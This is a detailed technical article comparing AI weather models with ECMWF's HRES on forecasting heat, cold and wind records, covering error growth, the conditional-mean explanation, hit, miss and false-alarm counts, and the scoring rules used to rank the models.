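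Zhang and colleagues also estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the error on random resamples of the data. The bands were similar, but a bootstrap that draws records one at a time also ignores the links between neighbouring records. Biegert and colleagues likewise assume independence for 2022 and caution that their intervals are probably too narrow as well.

Even if the bands were wider and overlapped, HRES's lead would not necessarily be in doubt. All the models forecast the same events, so a heatwave that is hard to forecast tends to raise all their errors together, and the difference between two models can be more certain than either error alone. In *Towards Fair Comparisons*, Biegert and colleagues point to block permutation tests as a way to assess such differences. These tests repeatedly swap two models' scores at random, in whole blocks of neighbouring cases, and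 count how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test for the errors on records. HRES also led in 2022, which adds to the evidence from 2018 that chance does not explain the result.

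## How errors grow with the size of the record exceedance

Zhang and colleagues found that, at a lead time of two days, the errors of all three AI models grew almost linearly with the record exceedance, which is the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The forecasts tended to be too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records.

HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly the same however large the exceedance was. HRES had a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records, much weaker than that of the AI models. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 preprint described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat records as well, but the published paper limits that statement to cold records.

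Across all weather in 2020, every model had only a small bias. GraphCast was slightly too cool, FuXi was too warm at lead times beyond seven days, and all the models slightly underestimated wind. A model that always forecast temperatures too low would do badly on heat records but well on cold ones, so a constant bias cannot explain forecasts that were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones.

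### How the plots group the records

Zhang and colleagues plotted the errors against a minimum exceedance, so the point at 2°C covers every record that beat the old one by at least 2°C. The point at zero covers all the records.

Suppose five heat records have exceedances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4°C, and the forecasts are too low by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1°C respectively. The point at zero on the curve averages all five errors, giving a bias of −0.7°C. The point at 2°C averages only the last two, giving −1.0°C. Because each point includes every record above its threshold, neighbouring points share most of their records, and the curve looks smoother than it would if each record were counted in only one group.

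This grouping does not create the upward slope. If larger exceedances become exponentially rarer, the records beyond a given margin exceed it by the same average amount, whatever the margin. A linear relationship between error and exceedance then keeps its slope and only shifts towards larger errors.

The right-hand end of each curve has a larger share of records from places with changeable weather, where forecasts tend to have larger errors anyway. Few tropical cells can beat a record by 4°C, because temperatures there vary little, while a Siberian cell in winter can do so more easily. The right-hand end also has far fewer records, and a handful of heatwaves or storms may account for most of them.

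### The size of the errors

Zhang and colleagues show these errors only as curves, but the plots' scales indicate their rough size. The table gives the highest value marked on each RMSE scale. The 2020 values come from slides that Zhang and colleagues prepared in May 2026, and the 2018 values from the preprint. The models share a scale in each plot, so each value should be close to the largest error that any of them reached.

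| Year and lead time | Largest minimum exceedance (°C or m/s) | Heat (°C) | Cold (°C) | Wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 2 days | 6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 2018, 12 hours | 4 | 2.25 | 7 | 5 |
| 2018, 2 days | 4 | 2.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 2018, 5 days | 4 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Errors were much bigger for large cold and wind records than for large heat records. This may be partly because cold near the ground on still nights is hard to forecast, and because strong winds often cover a small area, so a forecast that slightly misplaces a storm misses the grid cell.

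The scales for bias in 2020 end at about −5°C for heat, 10°C for cold and −12 m/s for wind, close to the ends of the RMSE scales. Squared RMSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, so the variance is small when bias and RMSE are this close. For example, if one model had a wind bias of −12 m/s and an RMSE of 14 m/s, bias would make up 144/196, or 73%, of its squared error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bias is the main source of the AI models' errors. Bias is not the main source of HRES's errors, particularly on cold and wind records.

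In their test on 2022, Biegert and colleagues fitted, for each grid cell, the rising curve that best converts a model's forecasts on record days into the observed values. This correction removed at least 85% of the squared error on records for every model, including HRES. The figure probably overstates how much of the error is systematic, because many cells have only a few records and a flexible curve can match a few points almost exactly.

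### Other lead times, regions and years

At lead times of 12 hours and five days, the AI models' errors also grew with the exceedance. The same was true of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in 2018 and of their operational variants in 2020.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped the bias in GraphCast's two-day forecasts of the largest heat records. The forecasts were generally too cool from the tropics to the high latitudes, and in every season. Maps for Pangu-Weather and FuXi looked similar, while HRES had a more even mix of forecasts that were too warm and too cool.

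Zhang and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a general problem with extrapolation, because heat records have different physical causes in different regions. It does suggest a common cause, but a model that always forecasts the average of the possible outcomes would also be too cool on heat records everywhere, even if it could extrapolate.

### A soft cap on the forecasts

Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap around the most extreme value in the training data. In the simplest case, a hard cap at the old record, the minimum error grows by 1°C for every degree above the record. If the old record is 41°C, the forecast will be at least 1°C too low when the temperature reaches 42°C and at least 3°C too low at 44°C.

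Under a soft cap, the forecast can exceed the old record, but only by a fraction of the actual margin. If that fraction is 40%, the forecast for the 44°C day is 42.2°C, which is 1.8°C too low.

"Neural networks struggle to reliably extrapolate beyond their training domain," co-author Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva said in the KIT press release. The equations in HRES have no such limit, because they also apply to atmospheric states that nobody has observed.

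The heat results rule out a hard cap on the AI models' forecasts at the old record. On records that beat the old one by at least 4°C, a capped model would be at least 4°C too low every time, so its RMSE would be at least 4°C. The RMSE scale for two-day heat forecasts in 2018 ends at 2.6°C, so the AI models must have forecast temperatures above the old record on many of those days.

For cold and wind, the same scale ends at 8, twice the minimum exceedance. At least one model's forecasts probably often fell short of the old record, so a cap at the record would not explain its errors either. The cap would have to lie well inside the training range, or something else must have added to the error.

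GraphCast's design does not cap its forecasts, since the model adds a predicted change to the current state and the total can go beyond anything in the archive. General trouble with extrapolation would not necessarily look like a cap, either. The slides by Zhang and colleagues give an example of networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily outside it. Arbitrary behaviour could produce errors in both directions, whereas the AI models' errors on records tend to go in one direction.

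### Forecasting the average of the possible outcomes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue instead that muted extremes follow from the training target and do not show that the model is deficient. A network that minimises squared error learns to forecast the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes still possible given what is known when the forecast starts.

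If tomorrow will be either 36°C or 42°C with equal probability, a forecast of 39°C has a squared error of 9 in both cases. A forecast of 42°C has a squared error of 0 or 36, which averages 18. The network therefore learns to forecast 39°C, which is 3°C too low if the temperature reaches 42°C.

A simple model shows how this bias depends on the exceedance. Let *Y* be the temperature in one grid cell and month, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let *F* be the conditional mean, so that

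*Y* = *F* + ε

where ε is the part of the temperature that nobody could have predicted from the starting information. It averages zero whatever the forecast is. Let *R* be the share of the variance of *Y* that the forecast explains. The variance of *F* is then *R*σ², and so is its covariance with *Y*.

If *F* and *Y* are jointly normal, the average forecast on days when the temperature turns out to be *y* lies on a straight line. Its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of *Y*, which is *R*:

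Average of *F* given *Y* = *y*: μ + *R*(*y* − μ)

Subtracting *y* gives the bias:

Bias(*y*) = −(1 − *R*)(*y* − μ)

If *R* = 0.95, the standard deviation is 4°C and the old record is 12°C above the mean, a day that just reaches the record has an average bias of −0.05 × 12 = −0.6°C. For a day 3°C above the record, the average bias is −0.05 × 15 = −0.75°C. The sign reverses below the mean, so the forecasts are too warm on cold records.

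The forecasts in this example are as good as the starting information allows. Across all days with a forecast of 30°C, the temperature averages 30°C. The bias appears only when someone picks out the extreme days afterwards, because on those days the unpredictable part usually made the temperature more extreme.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The forecast is the exact conditional mean. Real networks only approximate it, and training pushes Pangu-Weather and FuXi towards the median instead, which equals the mean in a normal distribution.
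- The mean, the standard deviation and *R* are the same for every day and place in the sample.
- Forecasts and temperatures follow a normal distribution even far out in the tails.
- The reference data contain no errors.

The model gets the direction of the errors right and predicts that they grow linearly with the size of the exceedance. It predicts steeper growth at longer lead times, when forecasts explain less of the variance. With *R* = 0.7, the predicted bias goes from −3.6°C at the record to −4.5°C at 3°C beyond it.

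However, it predicts far too little growth at two days. With *R* = 0.95, the RMSE rises only from 1.06°C at the record to 1.18°C at 4°C beyond it. The scales for 2018 reach 2.6°C for heat and 8°C for cold.

A change in the mix of cells as exceedances grow could explain some of the difference. In a cell with a standard deviation of 8°C and a record 24°C above the mean, the same formula gives an RMSE of 2.24°C when the temperature exceeds the record by 4°C. If most small exceedances come from cells where temperature varies little and most large ones from cells where it varies a lot, the combined curve is steeper than the curve for any one cell. But this shift should also raise HRES's error, which hardly rose on cold records.

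The unpredictable part of the weather may have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If so, the largest exceedances will come mostly from rare, large values that the forecast misses, and the error will grow by almost as much as the exceedance does. This seems more likely for wind than for heat, because a small shift in a storm's path can turn an ordinary day into one with record wind.

The 12-hour results are the hardest to explain this way. There is little uncertainty at that lead time, so the conditional mean should be close to the actual temperature, yet the scale for cold records in 2018 reaches 7°C.

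### Why averaging does not explain HRES's advantage

Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES does better on records because a single physical run does not shrink towards the mean. But a random pick from the possible outcomes has a larger RMSE on records than the average of those outcomes, as shown in the earlier example of a 40°C record day, and its bias is no smaller.

To see this, let *D* be one outcome drawn at random from the distribution of possible outcomes:

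*D* = *F* + ε′

Here ε′ has the same distribution as ε but is independent of it. The draw adds no information about what will happen, so ε′ averages zero even on record days. The average of *D* on those days therefore equals the average of *F*, and the two forecasts have the same bias at every exceedance. This holds for any distribution.

The table gives results for the example with a standard deviation of 4°C and a record 12°C above the mean. The last row shows a random draw from a system with slightly better information, enough that its conditional mean would explain 97% of the variance.

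| Forecast | RMSE, all weather (°C) | Bias at the record (°C) | RMSE at the record (°C) | Bias 3°C beyond (°C) | RMSE 3°C beyond (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean, *R* = 0.95 | 0.89 | −0.60 | 1.06 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| Random draw, *R* = 0.95 | 1.26 | −0.60 | 1.39 | −0.75 | 1.46 |
| Random draw, *R* = 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 1.04 | −0.45 | 1.07 |

Averaging can therefore explain why the AI models underestimate records, but it cannot explain why HRES underestimates them less.

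Wessel and colleagues found supporting evidence when they compared HRES with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. On heat records in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble mean more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to the lack of shrinkage in a single run. But another run of the same kind as the ensemble's should be above the mean only about half the time, even on record days, so HRES must differ systematically from the ensemble. It ran on a finer grid in 2022, and all the forecasts were compared against HRES's own starting states.

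### What else could favour HRES

A small advantage in information could produce roughly the pattern seen in the real comparison between HRES and the AI models. In the last row of the table, the random draw with *R* = 0.97 is less accurate than the conditional mean in ordinary weather, slightly more accurate at the record, and more accurate by a wider margin beyond it.

The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. In the 2022 test by Biegert and colleagues, HRES was generally best at telling larger records from smaller ones at short lead times, and Aurora was best at longer lead times. In their June 2026 study of forecasts for 2020, Biegert and colleagues found that GraphCast and FuXi gave more informative forecasts than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. They used the 1.5° grid and ERA5 as the main reference, both of which probably help the AI models.

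A flat error curve can come from exaggerated forecasts as well as from physical skill. Suppose a forecaster takes the conditional mean from the example and moves every forecast about 5% further from the long-term average. The bias on records disappears at every exceedance, and the RMSE on records becomes a constant 0.92°C. The RMSE in all weather rises only from 0.89 to 0.92°C.

HRES forecast too many heat records in 2022, but about the right number of cold and wind records. Exaggeration may therefore partly explain the heat results, but it is a less plausible explanation for cold, where HRES's curve is flattest.

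The main comparison uses ERA5 to choose the records, which makes the test easier for HRES. This advantage should grow with the size of the exceedance, because large exceedances are more likely to contain large ERA5 errors. That would steepen the AI models' error curves and flatten HRES's.

The test of the operational variants avoids this mismatch, but permanent offsets between HRES-fc0 and ERA5 can also distort its curves. On a ridge where HRES-fc0 is always 3°C colder than ERA5, an ordinary cold day can look like a large record exceedance, and the Pangu-Weather variant's forecast is then too warm by about the same amount.

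The GraphCast variant, which could learn the offsets, gives the cleanest comparison, particularly on heat records. Its error still grew with the size of the exceedance, so the reference data are unlikely to fully explain the growth.

The AI models may also forecast weather beyond their training range less accurately than the conditional mean would. Zhang and colleagues believe they do, and Wessel and colleagues accept that their own results do not rule it out.

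Values just below the old record would help to separate the two explanations. In the example with *R* = 0.95, the bias is −0.45°C at 3°C below the record, −0.6°C at the record and −0.75°C at 3°C beyond it, so it grows at the same rate on both sides of the record. A soft cap at the record would keep the bias small below that point and make it grow faster above it. The plots by Zhang and colleagues start at the record, so they cannot show whether the rate changes there. Training a model without certain extremes and then testing it on them is a more direct test.

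## How many records each model forecast, and how many it caught

The last two sections give errors only for records that occurred. For a warning service, it also matters how often a model forecasts those records and how often it forecasts records that don't occur.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A model forecasts a record when its value for a grid cell passes the old record for that cell and month. If the record then occurs, the forecast is a hit, and if it doesn't, the forecast is a false alarm. A record that the model failed to forecast is a miss. With *H* hits, *M* misses and *A* false alarms:

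Recall = *H* / (*H* + *M*), the share of records that the model forecast

Precision = *H* / (*H* + *A*), the share of its record forecasts that came true

Frequency bias = (*H* + *A*) / (*H* + *M*), the number of records forecast divided by the number that occurred

Suppose 1,000 records occur and a model forecasts 500, of which 400 come true. Its recall is 40% (400 of 1,000), its precision is 80% (400 of 500) and its frequency bias is 0.5 (500 divided by 1,000). Frequency bias equals recall divided by precision, so a model that forecasts fewer records than occur has lower recall than precision. Some studies instead report the miss rate, which is one minus recall, and the false alarm ratio, which is one minus precision.

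These measures don't account for the size of the error. If the old record is 41.0°C and the temperature reaches 41.2°C, a forecast of 40.9°C is a miss, although it is only 0.3°C too low. A forecast of 41.1°C is a hit even if the temperature reaches 46°C.

### The counts for 2020

Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models forecast fewer heat, cold and wind records than ERA5 contains, so they missed many of them (low recall). HRES forecast about as many records as HRES-fc0 contains, but slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

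On the coarser 1.5° grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that every AI model forecast fewer records of all three kinds two days ahead than HRES did. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast hardly any cold or wind records.

HRES's recall and precision depended heavily on which dataset was the reference. Against HRES-fc0, HRES had a recall of 68% and a precision of 44% on heat records, so it forecast about 1.5 times as many records as occurred. Against ERA5, the same forecasts had a recall of 25% and a precision of 35%, so HRES forecast about 0.7 times as many as occurred. The AI models beat HRES on both measures for heat when ERA5 was the reference. When HRES-fc0 was the reference for every model, HRES had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for heat, cold and wind.

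In Zhang and colleagues' results, Pangu-Weather's record counts alternately rise and fall from one lead time to the next, because forecasts for 12, 36 and 60 hours use its 6-hour network and those for 24, 48 and 72 hours use only its 24-hour network. The two networks differ in how readily they produce extreme values.

### Why a good average forecasts too few records

A model can forecast too few records even if it makes the best possible use of its starting information. The earlier example of the conditional mean shows why.

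If the forecast explains a share *R* of the temperature's variance, it varies less than the temperature does, with a standard deviation of √*R* × σ instead of σ. If the old record is *k* standard deviations above the average, the chances of passing it are:

Temperature: 1 − Φ(*k*)

Forecast: 1 − Φ(*k* / √*R*)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a value is less than a given number of standard deviations above average. With *R* = 0.95 and *k* = 3, the temperature passes the record 1.35 times in 1,000. To pass it, the forecast has to be 3 / √0.95 = 3.08 of its own standard deviations above average, which happens 1.04 times in 1,000, so the model forecasts about 77% of the true number of records.

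| Share of variance explained (*R*) | Record 2σ above average | Record 3σ above average | Record 4σ above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| 0.70 | 37% | 12% | 3% |

The shortfall grows as forecasts become less certain and records become rarer. This is consistent with FuXi forecasting very few cold and wind records at ten days.

A random draw from the possible outcomes has the same spread as the weather itself, so it forecasts the right number of records at every lead time, without any extra information about when they will occur. HRES computes one possible course of the weather, so its roughly correct counts are expected and aren't evidence of skill. For the same reason, the AI models' low counts don't show that the models can't extrapolate.

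AI models other than the three from 2023 also under-forecast extremes, including those that aren't records. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that most AI models forecast extreme heat over a smaller area than it covered. ECMWF's AIFS had the best recall of the AI models, but its recall fell from 17.7% at day 10 to 11.2% at day 15. Over the same lead times, the area where it forecast extreme heat was only about 65% as large as the area observed.

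### Precision–recall curves

A forecaster who knows that a model's forecasts of extremes are too mild can correct for it by issuing a warning before the forecast reaches the old record. Zhang and colleagues tested a range of such corrections by shifting every forecast:

Scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts

They estimated the standard deviation separately for each model, grid cell, month and lead time, and varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5. Suppose the old record is 41°C, the forecast is 40°C and the standard deviation is 3°C. A gain of 0.5 adds 1.5°C to the forecast, making it 41.5°C, which counts as a record forecast. Raising the gain produces more record forecasts, so recall rises, but precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall for every gain gives a curve for each model, and a higher curve is better.

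This partly offsets the tendency to forecast too few records. In the normal example, a gain of *k* / √*R* − *k* restores the correct number. For a record three standard deviations above average, the gain is 0.08 when *R* = 0.95 and 0.59 when *R* = 0.70. For a record four standard deviations above, it is 0.78 when *R* = 0.70. Each point on the curve uses the same gain worldwide, so it cannot correct every cell by the right amount.

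HRES still had higher curves than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind records at all lead times, and it also did better than Pangu-Weather and FuXi. This is stronger evidence for HRES than the raw counts, because forecasting more extremes does not by itself raise a curve. A random draw would usually have a lower curve than the conditional mean based on the same information, because the added randomness makes record days harder to tell from other days.

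The different references could still explain some of the lead. HRES was scored against the records in HRES-fc0, which contains far more cold and wind records than ERA5. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* also notes that precision tends to be higher when events are more common. The heat curves are the fairest comparison in this respect, because the two datasets have similar numbers of heat records.

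Lam and colleagues had used a similar method on less extreme heat, the top 2% of temperatures for the place, month and time of day. HRES had the better curve 12 hours ahead, but GraphCast had the better one five and ten days ahead. They found broadly similar results for the top 5% and 0.5%. Even temperatures in the top 0.5% are more than five times as common as the heat records of 2020, so the two studies' results do not necessarily conflict.

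The two studies also built their curves differently. Lam and colleagues multiplied each forecast's distance from the normal temperature by the gain, so the forecasts furthest from normal moved the most. Zhang and colleagues moved all forecasts for a given cell and month by the same amount. They argue that their method has a better theoretical basis because, under certain assumptions, a given gain corresponds to the same point of the forecast distribution everywhere. However, they calculated the standard deviation from the variation in forecasts over a month, which differs from the uncertainty of a single forecast. In the normal example, their argument holds only if *R* is the same in every cell.

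*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) compared four ways of building such curves, including both of these, for the top 2% of summer temperatures on land. The choice of method changed the precision and how quickly it fell as recall rose. Pangu-Weather's curve was generally below those of HRES and GraphCast with all four methods.

### Errors that the AI models share

Zhang and colleagues also coded each forecast and each reference value as 1 if it passed the old record and 0 if it did not, then calculated the correlations between them. For events as rare as records, the correlation between a forecast and its reference is close to the square root of precision times recall, so a model with 60% precision and 60% recall would score about 0.60. The table gives the results for two-day forecasts in 2020, from their preprint.

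| Correlation between | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES and HRES-fc0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| AI models and ERA5 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.21–0.31 |
| Pairs of AI models | 0.60–0.64 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Operational GraphCast and HRES-fc0 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Operational Pangu-Weather and HRES-fc0 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

HRES had the highest correlation with its reference for heat, cold and wind records, including when the operational variants used the same reference. GraphCast's operational variant was much closer to HRES on heat and cold than on wind.

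The AI models agreed with each other more than with ERA5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because of biases from their shared training data. Two accurate models would correlate even if their errors were unrelated, because they would often both be right. For GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on heat records, that correlation would be the product of their correlations with ERA5, 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.25. The actual figure is 0.61, so they share many misses or false alarms.

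Shared training data is probably only part of the reason. HRES and the operational variant of GraphCast had a correlation of 0.47 on heat records, compared with the 0.31 expected if their errors were unrelated. Some records are hard for any system to forecast, and these two also started from the same analysis. The correlation was higher between the operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, at 0.49 compared with an expected 0.20. A forecaster who checks one AI model against another therefore gets less independent confirmation than if the models' errors were unrelated.

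### The re-test on 2022

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues published counts of hits and misses from their test on 2022. They scored HRES and the operational variants of three AI models against HRES-fc0. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the *Science Advances* study, is one of the four authors. The test defined a record as that study did and likewise covered only land outside the Antarctic. It used only Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network for all lead times, from one to ten days, which avoids the zigzag.

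Aurora replaced FuXi, probably because WeatherBench 2 has no FuXi forecasts for 2022. Aurora's training included data from 2018 to 2020, which may contain values beyond the 1979–2017 records, but the authors think this is unlikely to have affected their conclusions much.

The first three columns of figures are the published results for all lead times combined. The last two convert them into cases per 1,000 observed records.

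| Record and model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Hits per 1,000 records | False alarms per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 | 531 | 990 |
| Heat, GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 | 301 | 298 |
| Heat, Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 | 184 | 182 |
| Heat, Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 | 268 | 112 |
| Cold, HRES | 48.7% | 45.7% | 0.95 | 513 | 432 |
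| Cold, GraphCast | 69.7% | 37.1% | 0.48 | 303 | 178 |
| Cold, Pangu-Weather | 94.5% | 42.6% | 0.10 | 55 | 41 |
| Cold, Aurora | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0.45 | 353 | 101 |
| Wind, HRES | 62.3% | 62.1% | 0.99 | 377 | 617 |
| Wind, GraphCast | 91.3% | 68.1% | 0.27 | 87 | 187 |
| Wind, Pangu-Weather | 95.8% | 76.5% | 0.18 | 42 | 137 |
| Wind, Aurora | 90.2% | 36.0% | 0.15 | 98 | 55 |

HRES caught the most records of every kind. For every 1,000 heat records, it caught 230 more than GraphCast but also had 692 more false alarms, so only about one in four of its additional record forecasts came true.

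HRES did better on wind. It forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records, but 62% of those forecasts were false alarms, meaning that no record occurred at the predicted place and time. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather missed far more wind records than HRES and had higher false alarm ratios. Aurora's wind forecasts were more precise than HRES's, but it caught only about a quarter as many records.

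These results apply only to land. When Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and the Antarctic, HRES's frequency bias for heat records fell from 1.52 to 0.36, so it forecast far too few instead of too many.

Recall on wind records was higher in the global test than on land for every model, rising from 38% to 53% for HRES, 9% to 19% for GraphCast, 4% to 33% for Pangu-Weather and 10% to 37% for Aurora. This suggests that the results on land partly reflect the permanent offsets between HRES-fc0 and ERA5 on high ridges, since there are no ridges at sea. Strong winds may also be easier to forecast over open water, so the offsets may not explain the whole difference.

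### When catching more records is worth the false alarms

The better forecast depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. Suppose a city can pay *C* to protect itself whenever a model forecasts a heat record, and loses *L* if a record arrives without protection. Using the figures from the re-test, the total cost per 1,000 records is:

- HRES: 1,521*C* + 469*L*
- GraphCast: 599*C* + 699*L*
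- Pangu-Weather: 366*C* + 816*L*
- Aurora: 380*C* + 732*L*

If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the totals are 621*L* for HRES, 759*L* for GraphCast, 853*L* for Pangu-Weather and 770*L* for Aurora. HRES is cheapest when protection costs less than about 23% of the loss, and Aurora is cheapest from there to about 71%. Above 71%, acting on Aurora's forecasts costs more than it saves. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are never the cheapest.

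This assumes that protection prevents the whole loss and that every record does equal damage. It also combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead, though a city would probably treat them differently.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for HRES and AIFS forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES was more valuable when protection was cheap compared with the loss, because it caught more events. AIFS was more valuable when protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. The better model also depended on the location and the variable.

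The comparison also assumes that the city waits until the forecast passes the old record. If an AI model forecasts too few records, the city could act at a lower forecast temperature and catch more of them, though with more false alarms.

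## How the choice of score changes the ranking

The April study's main measure, the RMSE on records, is calculated only from cases when a record occurred. Selecting cases this way can make a worse forecast look better.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose the old record in a grid cell is 41°C. Over 100 days, the temperature is 34°C on 99 days and 42°C on one. One forecaster predicts 42°C every day. Another is off by 1°C on each of the 34°C days and predicts 39°C for the hot one. On the record day, the first forecaster has no error and the second is 3°C too low. Over all 100 days, the first has an RMSE of 8.0°C and the second 1.0°C.

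Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. They also showed that forecasters can benefit from subtler exaggeration. In their simulation, each outcome had a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which made up two-thirds of the variance. They scored three forecasts on 10,000 outcomes, measured in standard deviations.

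| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The predictable part (the best possible forecast) | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| The long-term average every time | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| The predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerated forecast contains no more information than the best possible one and has ten times its squared error over all outcomes, yet it scores better on the largest 5% of outcomes.

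Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the effect with supermarket sales. A sales forecast is calibrated if items with a forecast of ten sell ten on average. But if the shop looks only at items that sold nothing, the forecast was too high for every item, because no forecast is below zero. Forecasts for the best sellers tend to be too low. Tichy recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome.

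Exaggerating a forecast improves its score on extremes less when the outcome is more predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that when the predictable part was large, the best possible forecast still scored best, even on extremes. In the earlier example, the standard deviation is 4°C and the record is 12°C above the mean. If the forecast explains 95% of the variance, adding 0.6°C to every forecast removes the bias at the record and cuts the RMSE there from 1.06 to 0.87°C, or by 18%. If it explains 70%, adding 3.6°C cuts the RMSE at the record from 4.04 to 1.83°C, or by 55%.

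Exaggerating a forecast improves its score on records least at short lead times, where HRES had its largest advantage. This scoring benefit more plausibly explains HRES's smaller advantage beyond five days.

### How the April study answered the objection

Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody should rank models by the RMSE on records alone. They offer three further pieces of evidence.

They first point out that the RMSE over all weather is similar for every model, so none of them seems to do well on extremes by exaggerating. This rules out the kind of exaggeration in the simulation, which multiplied the overall squared error by ten, but it would not reveal exaggeration confined to weather near the record. Suppose an unbiased model has an overall RMSE of 1°C and then adds 2°C to the one forecast in 500 that comes closest to a record. The squared error of those forecasts rises by 4 on average,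 so the overall mean squared error rises by only 4/500 and the RMSE goes from 1 to 1.004°C.

The precision–recall curves are a better answer, because false alarms reduce precision and forecasting more extremes does not by itself raise a curve. However, the curves do not measure the size of errors, and they are less convincing for cold and wind because the reference data differ.

The third piece of evidence is a comparison of HRES with the operational variant of GraphCast, limited to cases where both models forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors, although there were far fewer of these cases than observed records. Zhang and colleagues write that selecting cases by forecast completely avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

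Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes a hypothetical agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems only when system A forecasts at least 20 mm. The developers of system A can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. If the rule requires both forecasts to pass the threshold, the developers of either system can avoid comparison in the same way.

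How much the rule leaves out is a bigger problem here than manipulation, since nobody designed HRES or GraphCast with such a test in mind. In the 2022 re-test, HRES had 990 false heat alarms for every 1,000 records and GraphCast had 298. A joint set for that year would contain at most 298 of those 990 HRES false alarms, or 30%. It would also omit every record that only HRES caught.

In the joint test, HRES tends to give the more accurate value when both models forecast a record. Exaggeration is unlikely to explain this, because exaggerated forecasts would tend to be too extreme in these cases. But for cold and wind, the permanent offsets on high ridges probably led both models to forecast many "records" in ordinary weather.

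### Squared error on observed records

The two 2026 studies by Biegert and colleagues use scores that treat false alarms differently. Sebastian Lerch, lead author of *Forecaster's Dilemma*, co-wrote both. In the formulas below, *x* is the forecast, *y* is the observed value and *t* is the old record. The formulas apply to heat and wind, and the signs reverse for cold.

The simplest score averages the squared error over observed records:

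Records-only error = Σ *r*(*x* − *y*)² / Σ *r*

Here *r* is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if not. Apart from small differences in weighting, this is the square of the April study's RMSE on records.

The forecast that minimises the records-only error is the average of only the outcomes that would break the record. Suppose the old record is 41°C and tomorrow has a 99% chance of 36°C and a 1% chance of 42°C. The expected temperature is 36.06°C, but the best forecast under this score is 42°C, because the score excludes the 99% of cases in which that forecast is 6°C too high.

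### Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error

Taggart, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, looked for a score that emphasises extremes without rewarding exaggeration. His method splits the ordinary squared error into one part for values below a threshold and another for values above it. With the old record as the threshold, the upper part is:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = (*y* − *t*)₊² − (*x* − *t*)₊² − 2(*y* − *x*)(*x* − *t*)₊

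The notation (*z*)₊ means *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted error is the average of *s* over all forecasts, including those for days without a record. The formula simplifies in each of the four possible cases:

| Case | Forecast | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | above *t* | above *t* | (*x* − *y*)² |
| Miss | at or below *t* | above *t* | (*y* − *t*)² |
| False alarm | above *t* | at or below *t* | (*x* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *t*)(*t* − *y*) |
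| No record forecast or observed | at or below *t* | at or below *t* | 0 |

If the old record is 41°C, a forecast of 40°C on a day that reaches 42°C is a miss and scores (42 − 41)² = 1. A forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches 40°C is a false alarm of the same size, but it scores 1² + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3. In general, if the forecast and the observation are each a distance *a* from the record on opposite sides, a miss scores *a*² and a false alarm 3*a*². The ordinary squared error is 4*a*² in both cases. The rest of that error is counted in the score for values below the record, which is 3*a*² for a miss and *a*² for a false alarm.

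Taggart's economic interpretation helps to explain the factor of three. It treats the score as the average regret of investors who invest only if the forecast exceeds their break-even point, and who gain or lose according to how far the outcome is from that point. If their break-even points are spread evenly between 41 and 42°C, the investors forgo a gain of 0 to 1 unit (0.5 on average) after the miss and lose 1 to 2 units (1.5 on average) after the false alarm.

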